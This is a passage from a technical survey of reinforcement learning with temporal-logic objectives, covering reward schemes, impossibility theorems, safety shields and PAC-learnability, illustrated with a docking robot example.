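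The second example has only one pair, and its bad set is empty, so the problem isn't specific to Rabin automata. Suppose a building has two docks, and the robot has to dock infinitely often. It reaches the near dock with probability 0.9 and can then stay there forever, but with probability 0.1 it falls on the way. It always reaches the far dock, but can be on it only every second step. With a reward of 1 for each step on a dock, the near dock yields an average of 0.9 per step and the far dock 0.5. Raising the discount factor towards 1 corrected the choice between the short route and the detour, but here it still favours the near dock. That is the wrong choice, because G F dock requires only that the visits never stop, however infrequent they are, and the far dock satisfies it with probability 1.

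### Automata that guess, and when they may guess

To avoid the problem with pairs, Hahn and colleagues went back to Büchi automata but allowed some nondeterminism. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express F G dock by guessing at some step that the robot is now on the dock for good. It accepts a run if at least one way of guessing leads to infinitely many marked transitions.

A learner has to guess while the future is still random, whereas in a proof about a finished run the guess may depend on the whole future. Suppose the robot boards a lift that takes it to the first or second floor, each with probability 1/2, and leaves it there. It must end up forever on the first floor or forever on the second, which always happens. An automaton that guesses the floor before the ride accepts every such run, because one of the guesses is always right. In the product, though, each guess is right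 only half the time, so the highest probability of acceptance is 1/2 instead of 1.

The solution was the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It has an initial part without marked transitions and a final part in which every move is deterministic, and it guesses only when it jumps from one to the other. This alone doesn't prevent a premature guess, since the automaton that guesses before the ride is also limit-deterministic. Hahn and colleagues therefore used constructions that also ensure that the guess can be timed using only knowledge of the past, without lowering the probability of satisfying the property. In the lift example, the automaton can wait until the ride is over before it guesses.

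The jump becomes an extra action for the learner. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that a learner can't take back a wrong guess, but can guess differently in its next episode. The method relies on resets here too, although resetting the automaton is enough.

### A small chance of stopping at every marked step

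Hahn and colleagues add a sink state to the product so that the reward no longer counts visits. Whenever the agent takes a marked transition, the process moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues normally with probability ζ, which is just below 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and nothing otherwise.

An agent that takes n marked transitions avoids the sink with probability ζⁿ. If its run would contain infinitely many of them, it reaches the sink with probability 1, however rare they are. If its run would contain only k, it reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ) and so goes to 0 as ζ approaches 1. In the example with two docks, the near dock now scores 0.9 and the far dock 1, for any ζ.

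The construction replaces a recurrence property, which no prefix ever settles, by the guarantee property F sink, which a single event confirms. The price is that some failed runs get credit. How much they get depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Marked transitions on a run that violates it | Credit for such a run |
|---|---|---|
| F dock | none | 0 |
| G not stairs | every step before the fall | 1 − ζᵏ for k safe steps |
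| G F dock | every visit to the dock | 1 − ζᵏ for k visits |
| F G dock | every step on the dock after the guess, until the robot leaves | 1 − ζᵏ for k such steps |

For F dock the credit is exact, and the detour again scores higher than the short route. For G not stairs, the construction amounts to discounting. With ζ = 0.99, a robot that falls after 500 safe steps scores 0.993, and one that risks a 5% chance of falling at the start scores 0.95. These are the two policies from the beginning of the section, and their scores again put them in the wrong order.

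A higher ζ fixes any particular case. Let a be the satisfaction probability of a policy, and let f be the expected number of marked transitions before its run settles into the set of states where it will stay. Hahn and colleagues show that

a ≤ probability of reaching the sink ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

Among policies that depend only on the current product state, the best policy for reaching the sink is therefore also the best for the requirement if (1 − ζ) times the largest f is smaller than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. Suppose one policy always docks 20 times and then falls, while another docks forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls before its first visit. With ζ = 0.9, the first scores 0.88 and the second 0.8. The second scores higher only when ζ is above about 0.923.

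A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities doesn't know f or the gap either. It doesn't need them to choose ζ if some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1. Only such policies reach the sink with probability 1, so every ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right answer.

Even then, small values of ζ cause numerical trouble. In one experiment, Hahn and colleagues had Q-learning choose between a long chain of marked transitions that ends in failure and an unmarked chain that ends in success. With ζ near 0, the agent almost always reaches the sink on the first chain before it fails. After 20,000 episodes, the learner rated both chains as equally good, and its mixed policy satisfied the requirement with probability 0.5. At higher values of ζ, the learner distinguished the chains and the probability rose to 1. But high values make rewards rare, because an agent takes 1/(1 −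 ζ) marked transitions on average before it reaches the sink, or 10,000 for ζ = 0.9999.

The method worked on small problems. On 21 models with 3 to 122 states, a program with full access to the transition probabilities confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the learner found.

### The discount factor comes back

F sink is still a guarantee property, and Q-learning still needs a discount factor to learn how to achieve it. Without one, the algorithm can settle on wrong values. If an action leaves the robot where it is and earns no reward, the action's estimated value is the highest estimate for that state, so it cannot fall below an estimate that a few lucky trials have raised. A discount factor below 1 lowers such estimates over time, but it also brings back the preference for short routes. The learner now has two parameters that must both be close enough to 1.

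Bozkurt and colleagues build the discounting into the reward from the start and dispense with the sink. They use two discount factors, γ_B for marked states and γ for all others:

- In a marked state, the agent gets a reward of 1 − γ_B, and everything later is multiplied by γ_B.
- In any other state, it gets nothing, and everything later is multiplied by γ.

Both factors approach 1, but γ does so faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0. Time away from the dock then costs very little compared with what a visit pays. An agent that is always in a marked state has a return of exactly 1. One that starts in a marked state and comes back every n steps has a return of

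(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹).

For n = 100, this is only 0.016 if γ_B and γ are both 0.99. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the values Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments, it is 0.91.

They prove that as γ goes to 1, the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability, and that once γ is above some threshold, the optimal policy for the rewards is also optimal for the requirement. The threshold depends on the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies, which the learner doesn't know. Suppose the near dock still carries a 10% risk of a fall, which gives it a return of 0.90, and the robot can visit the safe dock only every 100 steps. With the factors above, the safe dock has a slightly higher return, 0.91. If the robot can visit it only every 200 steps, its return drops to 0.84, and the rewards favor the near dock.

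One of their experiments resembles the choice between the short route and the detour. A robot on a grid has to settle in one of several safe cells without entering unsafe ones, and it slips sideways in one move out of five. The shortest route from one corner enters an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that avoids unsafe cells with probability 1. In another experiment, the robot had to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger between checks, and notify an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this requirement has 47 states, so its product with a 20-cell grid has 940.

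*Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two schemes are closely related. Suppose there is no sink, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for its first marked transition, ζ for the next, ζ² for the one after that, and so on. A run with k marked transitions then earns

1 + ζ + ζ² + … + ζᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − ζᵏ)/(1 − ζ),

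which is the probability of reaching the sink, multiplied by the constant 1/(1 − ζ). Both schemes therefore rank all policies the same way. If the learning algorithm also discounts every step by γ, the result is equivalent to the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, with γ_B = ζγ. The factor ζ makes the rewards fit the requirement, and γ is there only to make the algorithm converge.

Hahn and colleagues compared the schemes in 207,900 training runs on 11 models, all with γ = 0.99999. The sink and the discount on marked transitions performed about equally well. A plain reward of 1 for every marked transition, which can favour the wrong policy, took longer than both on every model. It still led to the right policy on the model with the two docks, because Q-learning had not converged and so had not found the policy that the rewards favoured.

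Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, made rewards more frequent in another way. Their automaton has several sets of marked transitions and records which sets the agent has visited recently, so the agent earns a reward each time it reaches a set it still has to visit. Their guarantee also holds only when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

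How close is close enough? For the discount factor alone, a known bound answers this if the environment has n states and all its transition probabilities are fractions whose numerators and denominators are at most M. The threshold is then at most

1 − 1/((n!)² · 2²ⁿ⁺³ · M^(2n²)).

With 4 states and M = 10, the bound differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁸. Actual thresholds can be far lower, like the 0.9945 for the short route and the detour, but calculating them requires knowing the environment.

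### Why no fixed discount factor is enough

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this dependence on the environment is unavoidable if one only translates the requirement into discounted rewards. The translation can use the states, actions, labels and requirement, but not the transition probabilities. It must produce a reward function and a discount factor such that, for any transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the requirement. No such translation exists for the reachability requirement F dock.

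The proof needs only one choice between two actions. Suppose the robot can either drive to the dock or board a lift. Driving succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. At each step, the lift stays where it is with probability r and otherwise takes the robot to the dock.

1. If p = 1 and r = 1, driving always succeeds and the lift never moves. The rewards must therefore give driving a higher return, by some margin ε.
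2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which nothing can change the return by more than a small fraction of ε.
3. Let r be so close to 1 that the lift almost certainly hasn't moved by step t. The expected return from boarding it is then almost the same as before.
4. Let p be slightly below 1. Driving still has the higher return.
5. But the lift now reaches the dock with probability 1, and driving only with probability p. The policy with the highest return is the wrong one.

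With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for docking, using a lift that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving at each step is worth 0.090. Driving is worth more even if it succeeds only one time in ten. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 increases the lift option's value to 0.91, but the value falls back to 0.09 if the lift's chance of moving at each step is 1 in 100,000.

The proof covers rewards that depend on everything that has happened so far, so adding an automaton that only tracks the history doesn't avoid the theorem. The constructions by Hahn and colleagues and by Bozkurt and colleagues don't contradict it, because each is a family of translations, one for every value of the parameter, and which translation is correct depends on the unknown probabilities.

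Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for safety. Suppose the robot can park in one of two places. On the way to the first, it falls into the stairwell with probability 0.1, but once there it is safe forever. In the second, it falls with probability s at each step. If s = 0, the second place is better, so the rewards must give it the higher return. If s is positive but tiny, the returns hardly change, so the second place still has the higher return. But the robot now eventually falls with probability 1 if it parks there, whereas it stays safe with probability 0.9 if it chooses the first place.

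Alur and colleagues also show that the undiscounted long-run average of the rewards can express both reachability and safety. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) use this average for absolute liveness in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

Alur and colleagues also considered translations that may change the environment, as Hahn's sink does, provided one can still simulate the changed environment without knowing the transition probabilities. They left open whether such a translation could preserve optimal policies for all of LTL without a parameter that depends on these probabilities. For safety, they ruled out robust translations, in which a policy with nearly the highest return also has nearly the highest satisfaction probability. Learners need this robustness in practice because learning algorithms usually find policies that are only nearly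 optimal.

The obstacle is that a tiny change in the environment can drop the probability of satisfying a safety property from 1 to 0. Suppose the robot can stay parked beside the stairwell or try to jump across it. In one building, it never slips while parked and always fails the jump, so parking has satisfaction probability 1 and jumping has 0. In another, it slips with probability δ at each step while parked and makes the jump with probability δ, so parking has satisfaction probability 0 and jumping has δ. Jumping is therefore the best policy in the second building and the worst in the first, however small δ is.

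With discounted returns, by contrast, an optimal policy for one environment is nearly optimal for another if the two differ little enough. A robust translation would give G not stairs the same stability, which it lacks. Alur and colleagues conclude that no robust translation from safety properties to discounted rewards exists, as long as each step in the changed environment uses at most a fixed number of steps in the original one.

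## 2018 to 2026: shields, from preventing violations to keeping progress possible

Discounted rewards can't robustly express G not stairs, but the owner can leave this requirement out of the rewards and enforce it with a shield. The shield blocks actions that could lead to a fall, and the learner maximises its rewards with the actions that remain. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018. Unlike a monitor that can only halt a program, a shield lets the robot carry on with a different action.

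### How to build a shield

The construction has five steps:

1. Translate the safety property into an automaton that reads observations and actions, and that enters an error state as soon as it has read a bad prefix.
2. Describe the environment by a second automaton, the abstraction, which specifies what the agent can observe after each action. It contains no probabilities and can leave out anything that has no bearing on the property. It may allow events that never happen in the real environment, but it must not exclude any that can.
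3. Combine the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment chooses an observation and the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the property's automaton never enters its error state.
4. Compute the winning region, which is the set of game states from which the agent can win however the environment plays.
5. In each state, allow exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region, whatever the environment does next.

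Suppose a ramp leads from the hallway down to a wet tile beside the stairwell, and the dock is on the far side of that tile. The robot can't stop or turn on the ramp, and it may slide on the wet tile. It can also reach the dock through the office, which takes longer.

| Tile | Actions and where they can lead |
|---|---|
| hallway | wait (hallway), drive to the ramp, drive to the office |
| ramp | any action (wet tile) |
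| wet tile | any action (dock or stairwell) |
| office | wait (office), drive to the dock, drive to the hallway |
| dock | wait (dock), drive to the office |
| stairwell | any action (stairwell) |

To find the winning region, a computer starts with all tiles except the stairwell and repeatedly removes any tile where every action could lead out of the remaining set. The first round removes the wet tile, and the second removes the ramp. The hallway, the office and the dock remain, because the robot can wait on each of them. The only action that leads out of this region is driving from the hallway to the ramp, so the shield blocks only that action. It has to intervene this early because the robot has no safe action once it is on the ramp. The shield blocks the ramp whether the robot slides on one crossing in ten or one in a million.

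Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The learner doesn't have to discover any of this, only which water levels save energy, since the abstraction doesn't cover energy use.

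### Why the method suits safety properties

An agent can maintain a safety property one step at a time. From every state in the winning region, some action keeps the run in the region whatever the environment does, so the shield always leaves the agent at least one allowed action. A run that stays in the region forever has no bad prefix and therefore satisfies the property. The shield doesn't have to plan the rest of the run, and the learner can choose among the allowed actions in any way.

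The shield also blocks no more than it has to. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action, there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and all observations so far, in which the action has a positive probability of leading to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. The proof uses the fact that a safety property is always violated in finitely many steps, so if each step has positive probability, the whole sequence does too.

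A shield can either give the learner a list of allowed actions or wait for the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. With replacement, the learner may never find out that an action was unsafe, so the shield has to stay in place after training. In one grid world with a moving obstacle, Alshiekh and colleagues penalised some learners for every action the shield replaced, and those learners settled on longer paths than necessary. Only one learner found the best path. It received no penalties and ranked three actions at each step, and the shield took the first safe one.

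They also tested shields on a simulated car, the water tank and a version of Pac-Man. Each shield took less than seven seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In all the experiments, shielded agents learned better than unshielded ones.

### A robot that waits forever

The shield allows the robot to wait in the hallway at every step. If the robot waits forever, it satisfies G not stairs and the shield never intervenes, but the robot never docks.

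A filter built in the same way for F dock would keep the robot on tiles from which it can be sure of reaching the dock, which are again the hallway, the office and the dock itself. Waiting in the hallway keeps the robot in this set, so the new filter also allows it. The filter ensures that the dock stays reachable, but the robot may never reach it.

No filter can allow exactly the runs that satisfy F dock. A filter decides at each step from the prefix so far, so if it allows every prefix of a run, it allows the whole run. The runs it allows therefore form a closed set, but the runs that satisfy F dock do not. A filter that allows every finite wait also allows the endless one, so to exclude the endless wait it has to forbid some runs that do reach the dock. It could allow at most 100 waits, for example, but a limit of 1,000 would interfere less, and 10,000 less still. So F dock, unlike a safety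 property, has no least restrictive filter.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for their shield in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. The shield keeps every liveness goal achievable from each state the agent visits, but it does not enforce these goals. Something else has to make the robot dock, such as the reward, with the difficulties of choosing a discount factor, or a shield that puts growing pressure on the robot.

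### Growing pressure: strategy templates

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield of this kind. It enforces any omega-regular property, meaning any property that a Büchi automaton can describe, which includes everything in LTL. The shield takes an already trained policy that assigns a probability to each action, and changes these probabilities during the run.

An algorithm first computes a strategy template from the property and a map of the possible transitions. The template consists of three types of rule:

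- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It must eventually stop taking co-live actions.
- If it is infinitely often in a state that offers an action from a live group, it must take actions from that group infinitely often.

Every policy that follows the template satisfies the property, on every run or with probability 1, depending on which version the owner asks for. For G F dock, driving onto the ramp is unsafe. "Drive to the office" in the hallway forms one live group, and "drive to the dock" in the office forms another. For F G dock, leaving the dock would be co-live.

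The shield enforces these rules by counting. Let μ(a) be the probability that the trained policy gives to action a, and let g be a positive number called the enforcement parameter. The shield replaces μ(a) by

- 0 if a is unsafe;
- μ(a) − g · (number of times the agent has taken a) if a is co-live;
- μ(a) + g · (number of missed opportunities since the agent last took an action from the group) if a is in a live group.

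It sets negative values to 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Then it removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ and rescales again.

Suppose the trained policy waits in the hallway with probability 0.9 and drives to the office with probability 0.1. With g = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the probability of driving rises to 0.55 after 10 waits in a row. After 170 waits, the probability of waiting is 0.05, so the shield removes that action and the robot has to leave. With g = 0.01, the shield removes waiting after 1,700 waits.

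Fixed values of g and θ therefore amount to a deadline, and the shield forbids runs in which the robot docks later, as any filter for this property must. But the owner doesn't have to write the deadline into the requirement, and can raise g during the run, for instance when the battery is low. Anand and colleagues also prove that if every state is reachable from every other and the requirement is a recurrence property like G F dock, then small enough values of g and θ keep the average reward within any chosen margin of the trained policy's.

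They tested the shield on 383 random grids, from 5 by 5 to 13 by 13 cells, in which a robot had learned to collect reward and also had to keep visiting a goal region. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. In such grids, a policy that gives every action a positive probability already visits the goal region infinitely often with probability 1, but the visits can be extremely rare, so the experiment measured their frequency. The comparison method made the robot's choices more random. At a similar average reward, the robot with the strategy template visited the goal region much more often, while extra randomness never raised the frequency above a very low level. Raising g increased visits and lowered the reward, most steeply in the 189 grids where the goal region was far from the rewards.

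Anand and colleagues did not compare their shield with the closest existing ones, whose software was not accessible. In a second test, they used the shield to guide a simulated lunar lander onto its landing pad. The trained policy already landed safely, though not always on the pad, so a safety shield would have had nothing to correct.

### Giving up goals that have become impossible

Sometimes the goal itself becomes unachievable because the environment doesn't behave as the designers assumed. Georgescu and colleagues write specifications in Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), a fragment of LTL. Each specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these goals". Both the assumptions and the goals can include rules for single steps and requirements of the form G F. Computing a controller takes polynomial time for GR(1), compared with doubly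 exponential time for full LTL.

If an assumption fails, the specification no longer requires anything of the system, and the behaviour of the shield is undefined. Georgescu and colleagues therefore add a program that checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, the agent pauses and a repair procedure starts:

1. It weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened.
2. It checks whether some controller can still meet all the goals under the weaker assumptions.
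3. If not, it computes how the environment could prevent this, and uses the result to find a small weakening of the goals. It considers more drastic weakenings only when milder ones fail.
4. It computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

Their first test is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water and must be off after methane is detected, because pumping then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. After training, the experimenters let them occur together, which made the two rules contradict each other. The repair kept the methane rule and required pumping only when there was high water and no methane. The table shows results for the altered mine, averaged over 10 repetitions, with learners trained for 200,000 steps. Higher (less negative) rewards are better.

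| Controller | Reward | Episodes that met the repaired goals |
|---|---|---|
| fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| learner with a fixed shield for both original goals | −747 | 0% |
| learner with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The adaptive shield earned slightly less reward than the fixed shield. The fixed controller that met the goals did much worse because it couldn't take advantage of cheap electricity.

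The second test is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface before it runs out of oxygen. The agents trained for 10 million steps with oxygen falling by one unit per step. In the test, oxygen fell twice as fast once 48 of the 64 units were left. The submarine with the original shield ran out of oxygen in every episode. With the adaptive shield it never did, and it scored 59 points on average. A shield given the faster rate from the start scored 76, and two learners trained with safety constraints scored about 20.

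These success rates cover only the oxygen rule, a safety property. Georgescu and colleagues left out the liveness goal of reaching the divers because a shield cannot enforce it. In the printed record of one repair, the procedure's minimal weakening deleted the goals of rescuing divers at two of the depths. The submarine then met its new specification perfectly without being required to save those divers.

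### Shields with a risk budget

If every action carries some risk, a shield that blocks all risky actions leaves the agent with none to take. Many later shields therefore use probabilities. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation within a given number of steps if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. A state is safe if all its actions are below a risk threshold, critical if only some are, and dangerous if none are. If the robot slides on 10% of its crossings and the threshold is 1%, the hallway is critical and the ramp is dangerous. In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action.

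A threshold on the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because small risks add up. Two shields from 2026 limit the total risk instead.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses unknown transition probabilities. It uses samples, usually from a simulator, to compute an interval for each probability, and assumes the worst value in the interval. The shield also tracks a budget, the probability of a violation that the agent is still allowed. Each action must leave enough budget for every possible next state, so the total risk stays below the limit even in the worst case.

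Suppose the owner accepts a 5% chance that the robot ever falls, and the simulated robot has crossed the wet tile n times without sliding. For each n, the table shows the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk per crossing, and how many crossings at that risk stay within the 5% limit.

| Crossings without a slide in the simulator | Highest plausible risk per crossing | Crossings the shield allows |
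|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 0 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 139 |

A full shield allows fewer crossings, because the intervals for all the transitions have to hold at once. If the robot's work requires it to keep crossing, the budget eventually runs out. The robot is then idle again, this time because the shield forces it to stay on one side.

With the chosen confidence, every policy that the shield permits meets the safety threshold in the true environment, both during and after training. The shield becomes less restrictive as samples accumulate. In experiments on two versions of each of three environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action and state, these shields met the threshold. Shields built by treating the estimated probabilities as exact often violated it at small and moderate sample sizes, though agents using them frequently earned more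 reward. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once. The task policy pursues the reward, and the backup policy minimises the probability of a violation. At step t, the shield allows the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy acts. If the limits add up to at most ε and the backup policy is safe enough at the start, the probability of ever violating the property is at most ε.

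For an infinite run, the per-step risk limits must shrink towards 0. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) as one choice. With ε = 0.05, this permits an action with a risk of 1 in 1,000 only during the first five steps. For episodes of T steps, a limit of ε/T per step is enough, but in practice Goodall and Belardinelli track how much of ε remains to avoid excessive caution.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the agent knows:

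| Mode | Knowledge of the environment | When the safety guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| exact | all transition probabilities | from the first step of training |
| model-based | estimates from the agent's own experience | with high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| model-free | none | in the limit, once the learned values have converged |

The required number of visits grows with (H/ε′)² · S · log(AS/δ), where H is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent, ε′ is the permitted error, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With H = 30, ε′ = 0.01 and 100 states, the first two factors multiply to 900 million. The visits must also include the dangerous actions, as in the older problem of exploring without a model.

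Both modes that learn from experience usually reached the required safety level in small environments, and most shortfalls occurred in larger state spaces. When the probabilities were known, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in all four test environments. ProbShield, like robust shielding, divides its budget among possible next states. RECREG and ProbShield each missed the required safety level once, by 0.9 and 0.5 percentage points, both within the margin of error.

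Goodall and Belardinelli also applied RECREG to Seaquest with a learned neural model. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The time limit makes this a safety property, so an automaton with 31 states can check it. RECREG scored higher than the comparison methods and kept violations rare, but its guarantee here holds only if the neural model is accurate enough.

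### When the model is wrong

The main objection to shields is that their guarantee is only as good as their model of the environment, and Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge this as the main downside of their method. They reply that a model is unavoidable, because if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, nobody can identify them without one. They add that a rough model is enough and that their experiments justify the effort of building it.

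Their construction offers no protection once the environment departs from the abstraction. The game counts any such departure as a win for the agent, since the agent only has to succeed in environments that fit the abstraction. From then on, the shield allows every action. If a leak makes the office floor wet and the robot slides there in a way the abstraction excludes, the shield stops blocking the ramp.

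The later methods replace the assumption of a correct model with weaker ones. Robust shielding tolerates errors in the probabilities, but sampling cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the method assumes either that the possible transitions are known or that each one has at least some known minimum probability. RECREG assumes that if an action is too risky, this becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps. GR(1) repair can correct false assumptions, but it requires a description of the environment in finitely many discrete states, and the repairs can be slow for large specifications.

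Errors in the model also affect safety and liveness in opposite ways. A model for safety may include slides that never happen, since these only make the robot more cautious, but it must not omit a real one. A model for liveness must not include a route to the dock that doesn't exist. Anand and colleagues point out that an abstraction used for both would have to overestimate what is possible for safety and underestimate it for liveness, and they leave building one to future work. If their shield relied on a map that showed a locked door as open, it would push the robot towards that door harder and harder.

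Repair has the same limitation. In the mine, the goal that high water is always eventually cleared depends on the assumption that two consecutive steps without methane occur again and again. This is a recurrence property, so no finite record can refute it. If no such pair has occurred for a long time, the program that checks the assumptions can issue a warning but does not start a repair.

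## 2021 to 2026: which properties can be learned with a guarantee

Samples can't prove that a transition is impossible, so a shield built from samples needs an outside assumption about the building. A learner without a shield has the same problem, even if it can fall any number of times. Suppose the robot trains in a perfect simulator, and its owner wants a guarantee that after a stated number of steps the learned policy will be close to the best one. Whether such a guarantee is possible depends on the property, but not on whether it is a safety or a liveness property.

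### A promise for every environment

The usual guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The owner picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the property is within ε of the best possible. N can grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same N must be enough for every environment of that size.

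Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL property is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always determines whether it holds. "Reach the dock within 100 steps" is therefore learnable, while F dock and G not stairs are not. A monitor can detect every violation of G not stairs and no violation of F dock, but this asymmetry doesn't help a learner. The monitor checks a single run, and one fall is enough to establish a violation. The learner has to estimate the probability that a policy will satisfy the property over infinite runs, and no finite record, with or without falls, determines that probability.

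The theorem holds even for learners that can jump to any state and try any action there as often as they like. So the obstacle remains even in a perfect simulator, where exploring is safe.

At about the same time, Alur and colleagues published a related theorem showing that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety properties. They prove it by giving one safety property that isn't learnable, which leaves open whether others are. Yang and colleagues determine whether each individual formula is learnable.

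### Two buildings that look the same

The proof for F dock and G not stairs needs only a lobby with two buttons. At each step, the robot must press red or green. A press works with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in the lobby. In the red building, the red button leads to the dock and the green one to the stairwell. In the green building, the buttons are swapped. Once the robot reaches the dock or the stairwell, it stays there forever.

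Runs in which no press ever works have probability 0, and in every other run the robot either docks or falls. F dock and G not stairs therefore have the same satisfaction probability under any policy. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any policy. When a press first works, it takes the robot to the dock in one building and to the stairwell in the other. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings therefore add up to 1.
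2. The best policy in each building always presses the right button and succeeds with probability 1. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both buildings.
3. Suppose that no press worked during training. Both buildings produce such records with the same probabilities, so the learner's choice of policy can't depend on which building it is in. In at least one of the buildings, it picks a good policy with probability at most 1/2.
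4. The probability that no press works in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the buildings, the learner therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2.
5. To keep this at or below δ, the learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Probability p that a press works | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 |
| 1 in a million | 1.6 million |

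The learner can identify its building from a single press that works, so it uses almost all of these samples waiting for one. Every such building has three states and two actions, so a PAC guarantee requires a single N that is large enough for all of them. But any N is too small when p is small enough. This rules out bounds of any size, not only polynomial ones.

The theorem is about the worst-case environment, and not every environment has a safe place to wait. If the robot could also wait in the lobby, it could satisfy G not stairs by waiting and would have nothing to learn, but waiting would not help it satisfy F dock.

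### From two formulas to all the others

To cover the remaining properties, Yang and colleagues look for runs that end in an endless loop, where leaving the loop, however late, reverses the verdict:

- For G not stairs, a robot that stays in the hallway forever satisfies the property. If it falls after any number of steps, it violates it.
- For F dock, a robot that stays in the hallway forever violates the property. If it docks after any number of steps, it satisfies it.
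- For G F dock, a robot that stays on the dock forever satisfies the property. If it leaves after any number of steps and never returns, it violates it.

They call such runs uncommittable. For any such run, one can relabel the two buildings so that the lobby has the loop's labels. If the loop has several steps, the lobby becomes a ring of rooms. One button then leads to a place where the loop continues forever, and the other to a place where the run leaves it. Only one of the two destinations satisfies the property, so the learner again must find out which button leads where, and the same bound applies.

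Every property outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable run that satisfies it. If no reachable accepting loop in a deterministic Rabin automaton for the property had a path to a rejecting loop, a run would be certain to satisfy the property as soon as it entered an accepting loop. Every satisfying run would then have a good prefix, so the property would be a guarantee property. By a similar argument, every property outside the safety class has an uncommittable run that violates it. A property with neither kind of run is therefore both a safety and a guarantee property, which makes it finitary.

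For the other direction, Yang and colleagues build the product of the environment and a finite automaton for the finitary property. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, which happens within some fixed number H of steps or not at all. Known algorithms for episodes of fixed length then give a PAC guarantee. If the product has S states and A actions, the number of samples grows, up to constants and logarithms, as

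SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε.

This bound doesn't contain p, but it can be enormous. With 10 tiles, 4 actions and a deadline of 100 steps, the product has about 1,000 states, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ samples.

Finitary properties are learnable because a small error in the estimated transition probabilities has only a small effect within H steps. Over an infinite run, a slip probability of one in a million instead of zero can change the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, a follow-up from 2023, extends this reasoning to objectives with values other than true and false, which are learnable if they are computably continuous. Discounted returns are continuous because a long enough prefix nearly determines their value. Among LTL properties, only the finitary ones are continuous.

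This also explains how reward schemes for LTL can work without contradicting the theorem. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such schemes are PAC-learnable if their parameters, such as discount factors, are fixed. The learner would then find a nearly optimal policy for the rewards after a known number of samples. But whether maximising those rewards produces the right policy still depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

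### Fifteen algorithms in the lobby

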